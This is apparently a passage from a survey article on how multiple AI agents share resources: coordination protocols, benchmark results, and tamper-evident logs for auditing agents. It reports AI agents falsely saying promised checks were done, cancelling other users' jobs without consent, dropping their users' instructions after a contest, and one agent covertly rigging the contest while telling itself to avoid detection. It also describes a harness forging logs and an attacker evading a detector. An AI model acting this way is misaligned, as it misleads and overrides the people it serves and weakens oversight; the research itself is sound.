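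The hash check would also have protected B's update to the shared results file in the earlier lease example, because A's starting hash would no longer have matched. Unlike a lease, the check lets agents work on the same file at the same time, but the one that finishes second has to start again. A slow agent could starve. If Bob's agent needs 40 minutes and other agents change auth.py every half hour, it will never commit unless they agree to wait.

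If Bob's agent had disputed the conflict in step 4 instead of agreeing, either side could have taken it to an arbiter, which in another of the tests was a third copy of Claude. If nobody settles a conflict within a set time, the coordinator freezes the overlapping part, here auth.py and auth_middleware.py, and rejects all further commits to it. It also rejects new intents that lie entirely within the frozen part and accepts, with a warning, those that lie only partly within it. Freezing prevents conflicting edits but delays the work, so the security hole stays open in the meantime. An agent could exploit this to keep the files unchanged by disputing every change and then stalling. MPAC limits such delays by eventually forcing frozen conflicts to close.

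Each session also needs a rule for when changes take effect. In the post-commit model, an agent makes a change and then reports it. In the pre-commit model, the agent proposes the change, waits for the coordinator's approval, makes the change and then reports it. Qian and colleagues recommend the pre-commit model for agents from different organisations.

The choice affects how much the hash check can prevent. In the test, the coordinator held the files, so it could block an outdated edit. If the agents write directly to a repository under the post-commit model, Bob's agent has already overwritten Alice's fix by the time the coordinator rejects that agent's report. Somebody then has to repair the file, and Qian and colleagues have deferred rules for undoing such changes until a later version.

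Hashes also can't show whether two changes fit together. Suppose Alice's agent changes a function in auth.py so that it returns an error instead of an empty value. Bob's agent edits only models.py, which still relies on the empty value. Their scopes don't overlap and every hash matches, but the program breaks. The current coordinator compares only the lists of files or tasks that agents declare, so it wouldn't detect this conflict.

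Qian and colleagues measured how much time MPAC saved when three agents reviewed a set of changes to three connected modules:

| Seconds | Agents work one after another | Agents use MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Start to finish | 131.76 | 27.38 |
| Deciding, all agents together | 63.11 | 57.13 |
| Coordination overhead, all agents together | 68.65 | 3.02 |

Overhead, the time agents spent waiting for one another or redoing work, fell by 96%. But the baseline was a human-mediated process in which each agent waited for the one before it and conflicts were discovered only after the work was done. Much of the gain therefore comes from working in parallel, which a shared chat or a lock on each module would also have allowed. Without overhead, three agents that split 63 seconds of decisions equally would finish in 21 seconds. The figures come from a single run and measure only time, so they don't show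 whether MPAC is faster than a rival protocol or whether the reviews were good.

### When agents don't do what they announced

Bob's agent kept its promise to wait, but *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents are often less reliable. The study gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from real software projects. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. Each agent worked in its own copy, saw only its own assignment and could message the other at any time. The researchers then merged the two results and ran the tests for both features.

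Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks. A single agent that built both of a task's features succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks that seem to have been easier, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly change how often the agents succeeded. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in the first turn, compared with 51.5% of the others. Runs without conflicts also contained more mentions of specific files and line numbers. Such messages help agents avoid conflicting edits, but the merged program can still fail. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

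Khatua and colleagues then read the records of 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had broken down:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | An agent hears its partner's plan but works as if the partner's code won't exist |
| Broken promises | 32% | An agent promises a check at lines 100–104 and reports it done, but the check is missing |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

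With only 50 cases, the true share could be from 29% to 56% for wrong expectations and from 21% to 46% for broken promises, so we can't be sure which is more common. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may break promises less often.

More announcements would not have helped with the wrong expectations, because the partner had already announced its plans. A hash check would help in some of these cases, because it rejects an outdated edit whether or not the agent paid attention to the announcement. What MPAC can do about a broken announcement depends on how the agent breaks it:

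| Alice's agent announces | What it actually does | Result under MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| An edit to auth.py | Also edits an outdated copy of models.py | The hash check rejects the commit |
| An edit to auth.py | Also edits the current models.py | The hashes match, so the check finds nothing wrong |
| A new safety check in auth.py | Commits the file without the safety check | The hashes match, and the omission goes unnoticed |
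| An edit to auth.py by 3 p.m. | Never starts | The claim expires, but others may have waited for nothing |
| Edits to every file, with top priority | Edits one file | Everyone gets a conflict report, and the agents or an arbiter have to sort it out |

To catch the missing safety check, the agents would have to make the promise one that a program can test. Alice's agent could name the function it will add and supply a test that passes only if the function works, and the coordinator could refuse the commit until the test passes. Khatua and colleagues suggest similar measures, such as exchanging the exact form of a function call and testing the combined code before declaring it safe.

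The last row is harder to deal with because an agent loses nothing under MPAC by claiming too much or overstating its priority. Bob's agent gave way in the test, but it was a copy of the same model as Alice's agent and had no reason to insist. Agents whose owners lose money by waiting would need an arbiter or one of the payment schemes from the previous section.

### More claims than an agent can read

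An agent may also break a promise because it has lost track of it. Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, studied this in October with simulated agents that arranged meetings. Each organiser ran up to 20 negotiations at once, with five invitees in each. The model, usually OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, could hold only a limited number of messages in its context, the text it can take into account at one time. After two rounds of replies, the researchers asked it for new times for one of the meetings and counted how often it proposed a time that someone had already rejected:

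| What the organiser keeps, with 20 meetings | Proposals that repeat a rejected time |
|---|---|
| The newest messages | 97% |
| Whole conversations, dropping the least active | 80% |
| Conversations that the model chooses | 58% |
| Everything | About 11% |

Keeping every conversation used 10.5 times as many tokens as looking up only the relevant one. The best rule for what to keep also depends on the agent's role. Invitees did badly when they kept whole conversations, because their promises were spread across many of them. Even when they could see every earlier reply, they offered times they had already promised to someone else in 60% to 69% of cases. A short list of promised hours reduced this to 28% with 20 invitations. The study didn't test coding agents, but a similar list of open promises might also have prevented some of the failures in CooperBench. A coordinator that stores all current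 claims could give each agent such a list.

An agent has to read a message before it can respond to a claim or keep a promise. Sreedhar and colleagues compared agents that read messages in order of arrival with agents that read messages carrying a deposit first. The sender got the deposit back if the recipient read and answered the message. In groups of 1,000 to 16,000 agents, a requester had to find ten of the 24 agents that shared its interest. The researchers deliberately set the spam level high enough that agents reading in order of arrival missed every genuine request. With the deposit rule, requesters still found about 60% of the matching agents at every group size.

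Deposits stop helping once spammers match the usual amount. An attacker that paid half the usual deposit gained no advantage. When the attacker matched it, messages were in effect handled in order of arrival, and when it paid double, genuine requests went unread. An agent can instead let its model choose which messages to read from one-line descriptions. When agents could read only four of 32 messages, the model picked the relevant one 77% of the time, while every other rule found it less than half the time. But letting the model choose used nearly five times as many tokens as reading only the relevant message. When agents could read 16, the deposit rule always found the relevant message and used about a quarter as many tokens as letting the model choose.

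Unread messages do more damage when agents forward requests. In a simulation on a real email network with 1,005 members, when only half of the agents used the deposit rule, direct requests reached 42% as many of the right agents as they did when everyone used it. Forwarded requests reached only 5% as many. They travelled 3.7 steps on average under full adoption, and a single agent that doesn't read a request keeps it from reaching everyone further along the path.

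These results come from two simulated tasks, run with models from one company. To save money, agents with identical inputs received the same model answer, so a group of 16,000 agents made fewer than 16,000 independent decisions.

A protocol for claims still has to specify what happens when an agent doesn't answer. If silence counts as consent, an agent can lose a resource to a claim it never read. If it counts as refusal, one overloaded agent can block all the others, as in Ricart and Agrawala's algorithm. Sending fewer messages makes both problems rarer. If 100 agents each announce one claim to all the others, they have 9,900 messages to read in total, most about resources the reader doesn't need. An ordinary program can compare the claims' scopes and alert only the agents whose claims overlap. MPAC's coordinator already makes this comparison, and Qian and colleagues plan to let agents subscribe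 to particular scopes instead of receiving every message.

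## What changes when there is no central coordinator

MPAC's coordinator puts everyone's changes in order and can freeze a file, but the owners or an arbiter choose between Alice's and Bob's agents. Whether this counts as central control depends on the definition. *Defining Decentralization* (2026) reports that researchers have measured decentralisation in many ways but have not agreed on what it means. Some of the confusion comes from mixing up control and location. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), a design for an identity system, uses "decentralised" to describe control and "distributed" to describe location. A company with GPUs on three continents, in this sense, has a distributed system under central control.

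### Four kinds of power

Agents share a resource without central control if no single party can determine who gets it against the wishes of the others. A party could do this by deciding between claims, by putting messages in order, by keeping the record or by cutting off an agent's access. A protocol can give one of these powers to a single party and spread the rest:

| Protocol | Who decides between claims | Who orders messages | Who keeps the record | Who can cut off access |
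|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock server | Nobody; the first request wins | The server | The server | Whoever runs the resource, if it checks the locks |
| MPAC | The owners or an agreed arbiter | The coordinator | The coordinator | The coordinator, if it holds the files |
| Blockchain | Nobody; all the computers apply the same rules | The computers jointly | Each computer has a copy | Nobody alone |
| "A on odd nights, B on even nights" | Nobody; the calendar settles it | Nobody; there are no messages | Each agent | Nobody |

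How much each power matters depends on the rule for sharing. If the first claim wins, whoever orders the messages can favour B by placing its claim ahead of C's. A lock server therefore has central control even though its rule is fixed. If alphabetical order settled every conflict, reordering the claims would have no effect, although the server could still ignore B's claim. In a karma system, record-keeping is especially important because an agent with a falsified balance can outbid everyone. Cutting off access works under any rule, since an agent that can't reach the GPU can't use its turn.

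The server also can't control access to the resource itself. The advisory locks that Burrows describes, for example, can't keep other programs out of a file. MPAC's coordinator has more control. It rejects messages from unregistered agents and refuses changes to frozen files, but only the owners, an arbiter or whoever the dispute was escalated to can settle a conflict. Qian and colleagues assume that the coordinator behaves well.

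A blockchain is a record that many computers hold and extend together under common rules. In *what does decentralization really mean*, an essay reprinted by FEE, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, distinguishes how many computers make up a system, how many people or organisations control them, and whether the system looks like a single object. In a passage quoted in The Defiant's *decentralization upends governance*, he calls blockchains decentralised in the first two respects but centralised in the third, because everyone agrees on one state.

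*Defining Decentralization* points out that a cryptocurrency's computers may in practice all be in one data centre. *SoK* (2018), a survey of shared ledgers and their use in voting, warns that a few authorities could collude and restore central control. A blockchain also controls only its own record. If the record assigns slot 1 to A, C can still start a job there unless the GPU's operator checks the record first.

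The convention that A runs jobs on odd nights and B on even nights gives nobody authority over the schedule. This is also its weakness, because nobody can admit a new agent or give A the slot on the 14th if B has no job that night.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

*Worse Together* is the most direct test so far of what agents lose without a coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios in four environments, and in each scenario several users wanted more from a shared resource than it could supply. They compared a coordinator, which was a single agent serving all the users, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Some teams could exchange messages and others, the silent teams, could not. Most combinations ran 20 times per scenario, with up to five models. The results for the two Claude models, as percentages of the best possible outcome, were:

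| Environment | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team with messages | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget for research jobs | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Urgent appointments at a full clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
| Group orders and bookings | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

On the token budget, silent teams reached only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. One of the 25 scenarios shows why. Four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but a budget of only 100 million. All the jobs start automatically early in the evening, and most take 15 hours. Running together, they use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so if nobody intervenes, the budget runs out after just over five hours with hardly any jobs finished, and unfinished jobs score nothing.

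Some jobs therefore have to stop, and each agent would rather they were someone else's. B and C had the same problem with the last GPU slot, except that here an agent that does nothing is still claiming part of the budget. The budget would cover all of Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's, but only if Omar's and Rosa's agents yielded early in the night.

Larger teams did worse at this, and a larger share of their agents did nothing. Between teams of four and teams of sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. For Sonnet 5, that is a drop from about 2.6 active agents per team to 1.6. Paliskara and colleagues linked the lower scores of large teams to low participation, late starts and, above all, tokens used on jobs that never finished. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so this association doesn't prove a cause.

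The system let anyone cancel anyone's job, and agents built on the GPT and Qwen models intervened too freely, killing or shrinking other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, which makes sense because nothing finishes unless some jobs stop. But it's a poor way to choose which jobs to stop, because the agent least reluctant to cancel other users' work makes the choice. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones.

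### Leads, priority orders and unread messages

Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Some leads had sole control of the jobs and others only gave advice. Every version beat the leaderless team at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points, so even a lead without special access helped. Teams whose leads were told to rank jobs strictly by value also beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight.

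That last comparison is not quite fair to the coordinator. The leads had instructions to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." A coordinator with the leads' instructions might have done as well or better.

The merge-queue environment separates the effect of having a lead from the effect of knowing which changes matter most. Four users each want a change merged into shared code before a release, and every change must first pass automatic tests. In the hardest scenario, the tests need 130 minutes on a single machine and only 105 minutes are left, so the best plan drops the least important change. Some teams learned the release manager's order of priority. Others also learned from the lead's first message that the last change on the list was ruled out.

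| Arrangement in the hardest scenario | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the priority order | 97% | 67% |
| The same, with the last agent told to drop out | 83% | 95% |
| Team and lead that know the priority order | 45% | 67% |
| The same, with a cut line | 95% | 96% |

A lead without guidance made things worse. With the priority order and a cut line, teams averaged 97% of the best possible value over all three scenarios with both models. This was more than the coordinator achieved, though the coordinator didn't know the order. Both models could do very well without a lead. Opus 5 needed only the order, while Sonnet 5 also needed an instruction to drop out. The release manager had made the hard decision beforehand, so the agents only had to apply it. Each row with a priority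 order comes from about five runs, so the smaller differences between these rows may be chance.

The group orders went wrong because agents acted before they had read their messages. In one scenario, four colleagues share a dinner budget of $92. Darius, who can't eat gluten, has left a note saying that two plain side dishes are enough for him and that the others should eat properly. The order that follows his note costs $91.90. His agent has to pass on his request before another agent places the order.

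Across 25 scenarios and four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the user's request in 94% to 99% of completed team runs, but had it in context in only 47% to 67%. Requests that the agent hadn't yet seen were much less likely to succeed. Agents also overrode one another. In 65% to 77% of team runs, at least one edit went against the user's request, for example by removing an item the user had asked for.

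Paliskara and colleagues reran failed team runs with several fixes. Letting only a lead place the dinner order made almost no difference. Blocking the order until the agent had read all its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed runs and 62% of Sonnet 5's, compared with 46% and 30% when the runs were repeated without a fix. The block is a small piece of software that doesn't decide what to order. It works because the agents already had someone to place the order and only needed to read their messages first.

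### When silent teams did better

In the clinic scheduling task, teams whose agents could message each other sometimes did worse than silent teams. Each of the 17 to 52 callers had an agent, and the calendar was full. An agent with an urgent patient had to move a routine appointment to a new time. On runs that both kinds of team completed, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81.0% of urgent patients, compared with 69.5% for teams that could send messages. For Qwen3.8-max, the figures were 80.9% and 76.5%. GPT-5.6-terra was the only one of the five models whose silent teams did worse, by about three percentage points.

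These teams were less silent than the name suggests, because all the agents could read and write the same patient notes and see the same calendar. A shared record can replace many messages without interrupting anyone. The researchers with the token budget had a dashboard that showed every job, but they had nowhere to note which ones mattered.

Notes were not always enough when the facts about a patient arrived in different calls, as they did in half of the scenarios. For example, a 77-year-old man on the blood thinner warfarin rings to postpone next week's blood test. An hour later, his daughter rings another agent about her inhaler and mentions that he started an antibiotic last night. The combination of drugs means he needs the test today, but neither call sounds urgent. In such cases, silent Qwen3.8-max teams did as well as the coordinator, while silent teams of every other model did worse.

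In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams with messages failed a patient in these scenarios, some agent had all the facts by the end of the run, so more information wouldn't have helped most of these patients. The agents often booked a later day because they were reluctant to move anyone. When Paliskara and colleagues told them to look for a routine appointment they could move, and to book before ending the call, their success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's rate was 84.3%, but it didn't get these instructions, so we can't tell whether it would still have trailed with them. The clinic scenarios also favour coordinators, because the researchers had screened the scenarios to make sure a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle them.

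### Orders that can't all be carried out

In all these scenarios, the users could have reached a reasonable compromise. The three agents that Anthropic told to translate one server program into three different languages had much less room for one, because at most one version could end up in use. Anthropic sorted its 120 episodes per model by how they ended:

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out |
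| Passivity | All but one agent gave up |
| Truce | All three agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| Not settled | The agents were still in conflict when time ran out |

All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, but each agent was following an order from its own user. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens unresolved. In many truces, the agents apologised, undid the damage and asked a person to step in.

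In several Mythos 5 runs, the truce went further: the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and in its reasoning it warned itself not to be seen doing so.

The speed test ended the conflict, which has value because a server that three agents keep replacing is no use to anyone. At least two of the three users had to be disappointed, so a dropped instruction doesn't by itself show that an agent failed. But the losing agents gave up a choice that belonged to their users. Suppose one user had chosen Go because everyone on the team could maintain a Go program. A speed test doesn't measure that, and the agent couldn't know whether the user would have accepted the result.

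It would be better if the agents stopped work, told their users about the conflict and let them choose. But this takes longer, and an agent that asks about every obstacle isn't very autonomous. A contest is a reasonable substitute when its result is easy to reverse and the users hear about it promptly, or when they have agreed to it beforehand. Anthropic's definition of a truce covers both kinds of ending, so Mythos 5's truce rate of 98% doesn't measure how often users would have approved of the terms.

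### Why not always use a coordinator?

A single coordinator could have seen the three conflicting orders at once and asked which one to follow. Along with the results from *Worse Together*, this suggests an argument for using one everywhere:

1. One coordinator with everyone's requests allocates a resource better than separate agents do.
2. All the principals trust some party to be that coordinator.
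3. The coordinator can get all the information it needs.
4. It will not fail.
5. Agents that share a resource should therefore always use a coordinator.

The claim about better results holds for many tasks but not for all. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure while keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. Some teams had an orchestrator that divided up the work and checked it, and others debated as equals. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the preprint of the study, gave these average success rates:

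| Task | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Team of equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Paliskara and colleagues' coordinator corresponds to the single agent in this table, and their team with a lead corresponds to the team with an orchestrator. Teams did much better than single agents on financial analysis, where agents can study regulations, company filings and operations separately. They did much worse on Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before and a single agent can look up a recipe and follow it. Whether the task could be split into independent parts mattered more than whether the team had an orchestrator. Averaged over all tasks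 and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

The best predictor was a single agent's success rate. Once this exceeded about 45%, adding agents was unlikely to help. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of using a team in 94% of cases on two further sets of tasks, and the full statistical model identified the best structure in 87% of held-out cases. However, the model explained only a little over a third of the variation in success, and Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical rule, not a universal one.

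The rule may not carry over to agents with different users, because all the agents in this study shared a goal. Sonnet 5's coordinator got only 32% of the possible value from the token budget, and the team got even less, 12%. The comparison is loose because the two percentages measure different things. Still, the researchers' agents had to settle whose jobs mattered most, which agents with a common goal never have to do.

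#### Rivals and trust

*SoK* quotes a definition of a decentralised system as one in which "no single authority is fully trusted by all others". Suppose A, B and C work for competing companies and A's owner offers to run the coordinator. B's and C's owners would have to worry about favouritism and secrecy, since the coordinator would learn what they were training and when. The leads in *Worse Together* avoided this problem because every user's message told the agents to go along with the lead. A competitor might not send such a message.

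Rival owners don't need to trust a coordinator fully. If they agree on a rule beforehand, such as strict rotation, the coordinator only has to announce whose turn it is, and any owner can check the announcement against the calendar. If the coordinator instead judges whose job is most valuable, an owner can't tell a biased decision from an honest one. A coordinator that few owners trust can therefore still be useful if it has little discretion. An outside arbiter can handle the remaining disputes, but the owners have to agree on the arbiter before a dispute arises, because afterwards each will want one likely to take its side.

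#### Rivals and information

The coordinator for the token budget had unusually candid users. Nadia explained her jobs would provide evidence for a decision on Monday. Omar said his were routine and the coordinator could drop as many as necessary, and Rosa said Friday would be fine for hers. The coordinator received all of this in its opening message and only had to act on it.

If the four had been rivals, Omar and Rosa would have lost the whole night by being honest. Each would have done better to invent a deadline, leaving the coordinator with four urgent requests and no way to rank them. The coordinator could charge for slots so that no one gains by lying, but then the result depends on the payment scheme, and the coordinator's view of the whole adds little. Separate agents face the same lies, so lying is no reason to prefer them to a coordinator. But it does mean that *Worse Together*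 probably overstates how much rivals would gain from having one.

Even complete and honest information doesn't guarantee a good decision. When the facts at the clinic were spread across several calls, the Sonnet 5 coordinator received all of them but succeeded with only 60% of urgent patients.

#### Rivals and failure

If a coordinator crashes, the agents that depend on it have to stop. Under MPAC, agents may plan during an outage but must not change anything. Afterwards, the coordinator rebuilds its state from a saved copy and its log. MPAC doesn't automatically merge changes an agent made during the outage, because the owners have to decide which version counts. Qian and colleagues call the coordinator a single point of failure and haven't yet tested what happens if two coordinators are active at once.

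Removing the coordinator can make a protocol more fragile. If a coordinator is reachable 99% of the time, the agents can work 99% of the time. Ricart and Agrawala's algorithm has no coordinator but needs a reply from every agent, so a group of 100 agents, each reachable 99% of the time, would be stuck more often than not. A convention such as assigning agents to odd or even nights is less fragile than either because it needs no replies.

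A coordinator can also catch other agents' errors before they spread. In the preprint, Kim and colleagues estimated the extra work from coordination failures, relative to a single agent, at a factor of 4.4 with an orchestrator, 7.8 among equals and 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody checked the results. But nobody checks the orchestrator, and rivals would have to ask whether an error in A's favour was an accident.

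The agents could keep a convention for outages, such as following the rotation if the coordinator hasn't announced tonight's slots by 9:55 p.m. This works if the coordinator has crashed. But if only B has lost its connection, B follows the rotation while A and C follow the coordinator, and two jobs may start in the same slot. B can't tell the two cases apart without hearing from the others, so the machine still needs to reject a second job.

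## Checking whether agents kept to the protocol

Suppose the machine doesn't reject the second job. B's and C's jobs crash in slot 2, and each owner blames the other's agent. To settle the matter, somebody has to examine the evidence, which may answer up to four questions:

| Question | What can answer it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the claim? | A digital signature that only B's key could have produced | Whether B did what it announced |
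| What did B do? | The machine's record of which jobs ran | Whether a rule forbade it |
| Did B break a rule? | That record and the rule in force that night | Whether B's owner wanted the job to run |
| Did B serve its owner's purpose? | The owner's instructions | How to read them if they are unclear |

A signature identifies only a key, and connecting the key to a legal person takes further evidence.

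*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented case of a firm that states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms in its chat window. The mail gateway's record shows that the email went out. But the firm's policy requires an approval naming the recipient and the attachment to be recorded on a separate server, and the server has no such approval. The email broke the policy, although the user apparently agreed to it. Even a proper approval wouldn't show whether the user understood what was in the attachment.

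Zhao recommends settling four things before anyone looks at a record: the version of the policy, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent respects the rotation" is too vague to check. A checkable claim would be "The machine's job record shows that every job A ran in March fell on a night that version 3 of the rotation gave to A." The records may support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecided. If a disk failure destroyed one night's record, that night is undecided, and an auditor who reported a violation would be guessing.

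### Logs that reveal tampering

A hash-chained log stores a hash with every entry and calculates it from the entry and the previous hash. In this example, H is the hash function:

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21:50, A claims slot 1 | h₁ = H(starting value, entry 1) |
| 2 | 21:52, B claims slot 2 | h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2) |
| 3 | 21:53, C claims slot 2 | h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3) |

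Suppose C's owner keeps the log and wants C's claim to come first. If the owner changes B's time to 21:54, entry 2 no longer matches h₂. Recalculating h₂ creates a mismatch at h₃, because h₃ was computed from the old h₂. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain.

The owner could instead recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards. The new chain would be consistent, so only someone with a copy of the old h₃ could tell that it had changed. The same is true if the owner cuts off the last entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling agents' use of tools, which lets operators detect both changes by storing the latest hash in an outside archive that nobody can overwrite. Agents can also sign their latest hash and send it to one another, so that none of them can later deny what its log contained.

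### What a log leaves out

If C starts a job in slot 1 and never logs it, all three hashes remain correct. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, lists completeness as a non-goal because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

Zhao proves that better signatures can't fix this. Suppose C ran a forbidden job last night and left it out of its log. The log would be identical if C had run only the jobs listed, so an auditor who reads only that log can't tell whether C broke the protocol. One authentic record of a forbidden job is enough to show a breach, but showing that there was no breach takes a record that would have included any forbidden job C ran.

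An agent's record usually comes from its harness, the software that runs the model and calls tools for it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They then added a hash chain to one harness and made that harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

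Omissions also happen without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies were missing from the record in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5, either for this reason or for one other.

Careful reading doesn't help much. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records and mixed them with the originals. The AI reader best at telling them apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

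A second record, which the harness couldn't write to, worked far better. It logged the messages between harness and model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. An automated comparison of the two records caught 64 of 66 alterations in a test whose rules the researchers had fixed beforehand, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An AI attacker that knew the rules found one way to avoid detection, by repeating a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A one-line fix closed this gap, and the attacker's next 50 attempts failed. The tests covered only five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, and the method works only if the harness can't bypass the second record.

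For GPU slots, the machine can keep the second record, because every job has to run on it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), a draft by an independent researcher, applies this idea to any service that agents call. The service signs a receipt for what it received, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. *Foundation Protocol* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also proposes receipts for metered use as a standard part of interactions between agents. A receipt is only as reliable as whoever writes it, so if A's owner also runs the machine, B and C have reason to want a record from another party as well.

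Records also need enough detail to settle disputes. Zhao notes that a September 2026 draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, requires tamper-evident audit records, but that the minimum fields don't include an action's details, such as an email's recipient. If a record showed only that A "started a job", without the slot or the time, it couldn't settle a dispute over slot 2.

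### Replaying an agent's log

Once a log is complete, someone still has to compare it with the rules. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a way for computers with different owners to do this for one another. Its example is a protocol for resource claims in which each computer has 10 units of a resource, such as storage. A computer must grant a request if it has enough units left. Otherwise, it has to wait until someone releases some.

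Suppose B grants A 5 units and then, while A still has them, grants C 8. B has promised 13 units out of 10, but A and C have each received a perfectly normal reply. PeerReview exposes B as follows:

1. B keeps a hash-chained log of all its messages and attaches its latest hash, signed, to each one it sends. Recipients acknowledge a message with a signed hash of their own, so each side can prove that the other logged it.
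2. A and C forward B's signed hashes to B's witnesses, a few other computers whose task is to check B.
3. The witnesses ask B for the part of its log that connects these hashes. If B kept one log for A and another for C, the hashes wouldn't fit on a single chain, and this would prove that B had cheated.
4. The witnesses feed the requests in B's log into a reference program that follows the protocol. With 5 units left, the program makes C wait. B's log shows a grant of 8, and the mismatch is proof that anyone can check.

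If B doesn't answer in step 3, the others treat it as suspected until it does, because it may just have a bad connection.

PeerReview never exposes a computer that followed the protocol. It also eventually detects every breach that affects an honest computer, provided that each computer that breaks the protocol has at least one honest witness. However, it detects breaches only after the damage is done, and it may identify an accomplice instead of the computer that first broke the protocol. For example, if computer C breaks a rule in a message to computer B and B covers for it, a third computer, A, can't detect C's breach.

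If up to 10% of 1,000 computers may be dishonest, each needs 100 witnesses to guarantee that at least one is honest. By Haeberlen and colleagues' formula, five are enough if the group accepts a 1% risk that some computer has only dishonest witnesses. Even two witnesses per file server cut each server's capacity to about a third, because it had to repeat the work of two others. Five per computer raised traffic in an email system from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

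The method enforces a protocol only as written. The protocol in this example allows deadlock, so the witnesses don't treat deadlock as a violation.

### When the agent is a language model

Replay assumes that the same inputs produce the same outputs. An ordinary program can log any random numbers it uses so that they can be replayed, but this isn't enough for many language models. As *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains, a model on a shared server can give different answers even at temperature 0, because rounding varies slightly with how the server groups requests. So a mismatch between B's log and a second run of B's model would prove nothing.

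One solution is to log the model's output as if it were an input and replay only the software around it. *Causal Agent Replay* does this to trace what caused an agent's failure. The replay can show that B's software sent the message logged as the model's output, but not that the model would have written that message.

Another method is to check statistically whether the output came from the right model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares each token with what a trusted copy of the model predicts from the same random seed. If the provider ran the right model, the two differ only slightly. When a provider had saved money by running a more coarsely rounded version, the test detected it almost perfectly from 300 tokens, at no extra cost to the provider. A third method, *LLM-42* (2026), makes a model's output exactly repeatable, but only for tasks that need it, such as audits.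 These methods require access to the model and the full prompt, which B's owner may not want to give to a rival. They also can't show that the model's choice was allowed.

Fortunately, an auditor often doesn't need to know how B reached its decision. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that where a system has a formal specification, auditors could check the log against that instead of replaying it. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) makes a similar point about business processes: two runs don't have to be identical if they agree on the properties that matter to the process. Many rules for sharing a resource concern only messages and use, but some concern reasons:

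| Rule | Can an auditor check it? |
|---|---|
| At most one job per slot | Yes, from the machine's record |
| Post a claim before starting | Yes, from the log of claims and the machine's record |
| Give up the slot by 6 a.m. | Yes, from the machine's record |
| Call a job urgent only if it is | Only with outside evidence, such as a contract with a deadline |
| Don't move a job forward just to win an ally | No, because the record shows the move and not the reason |

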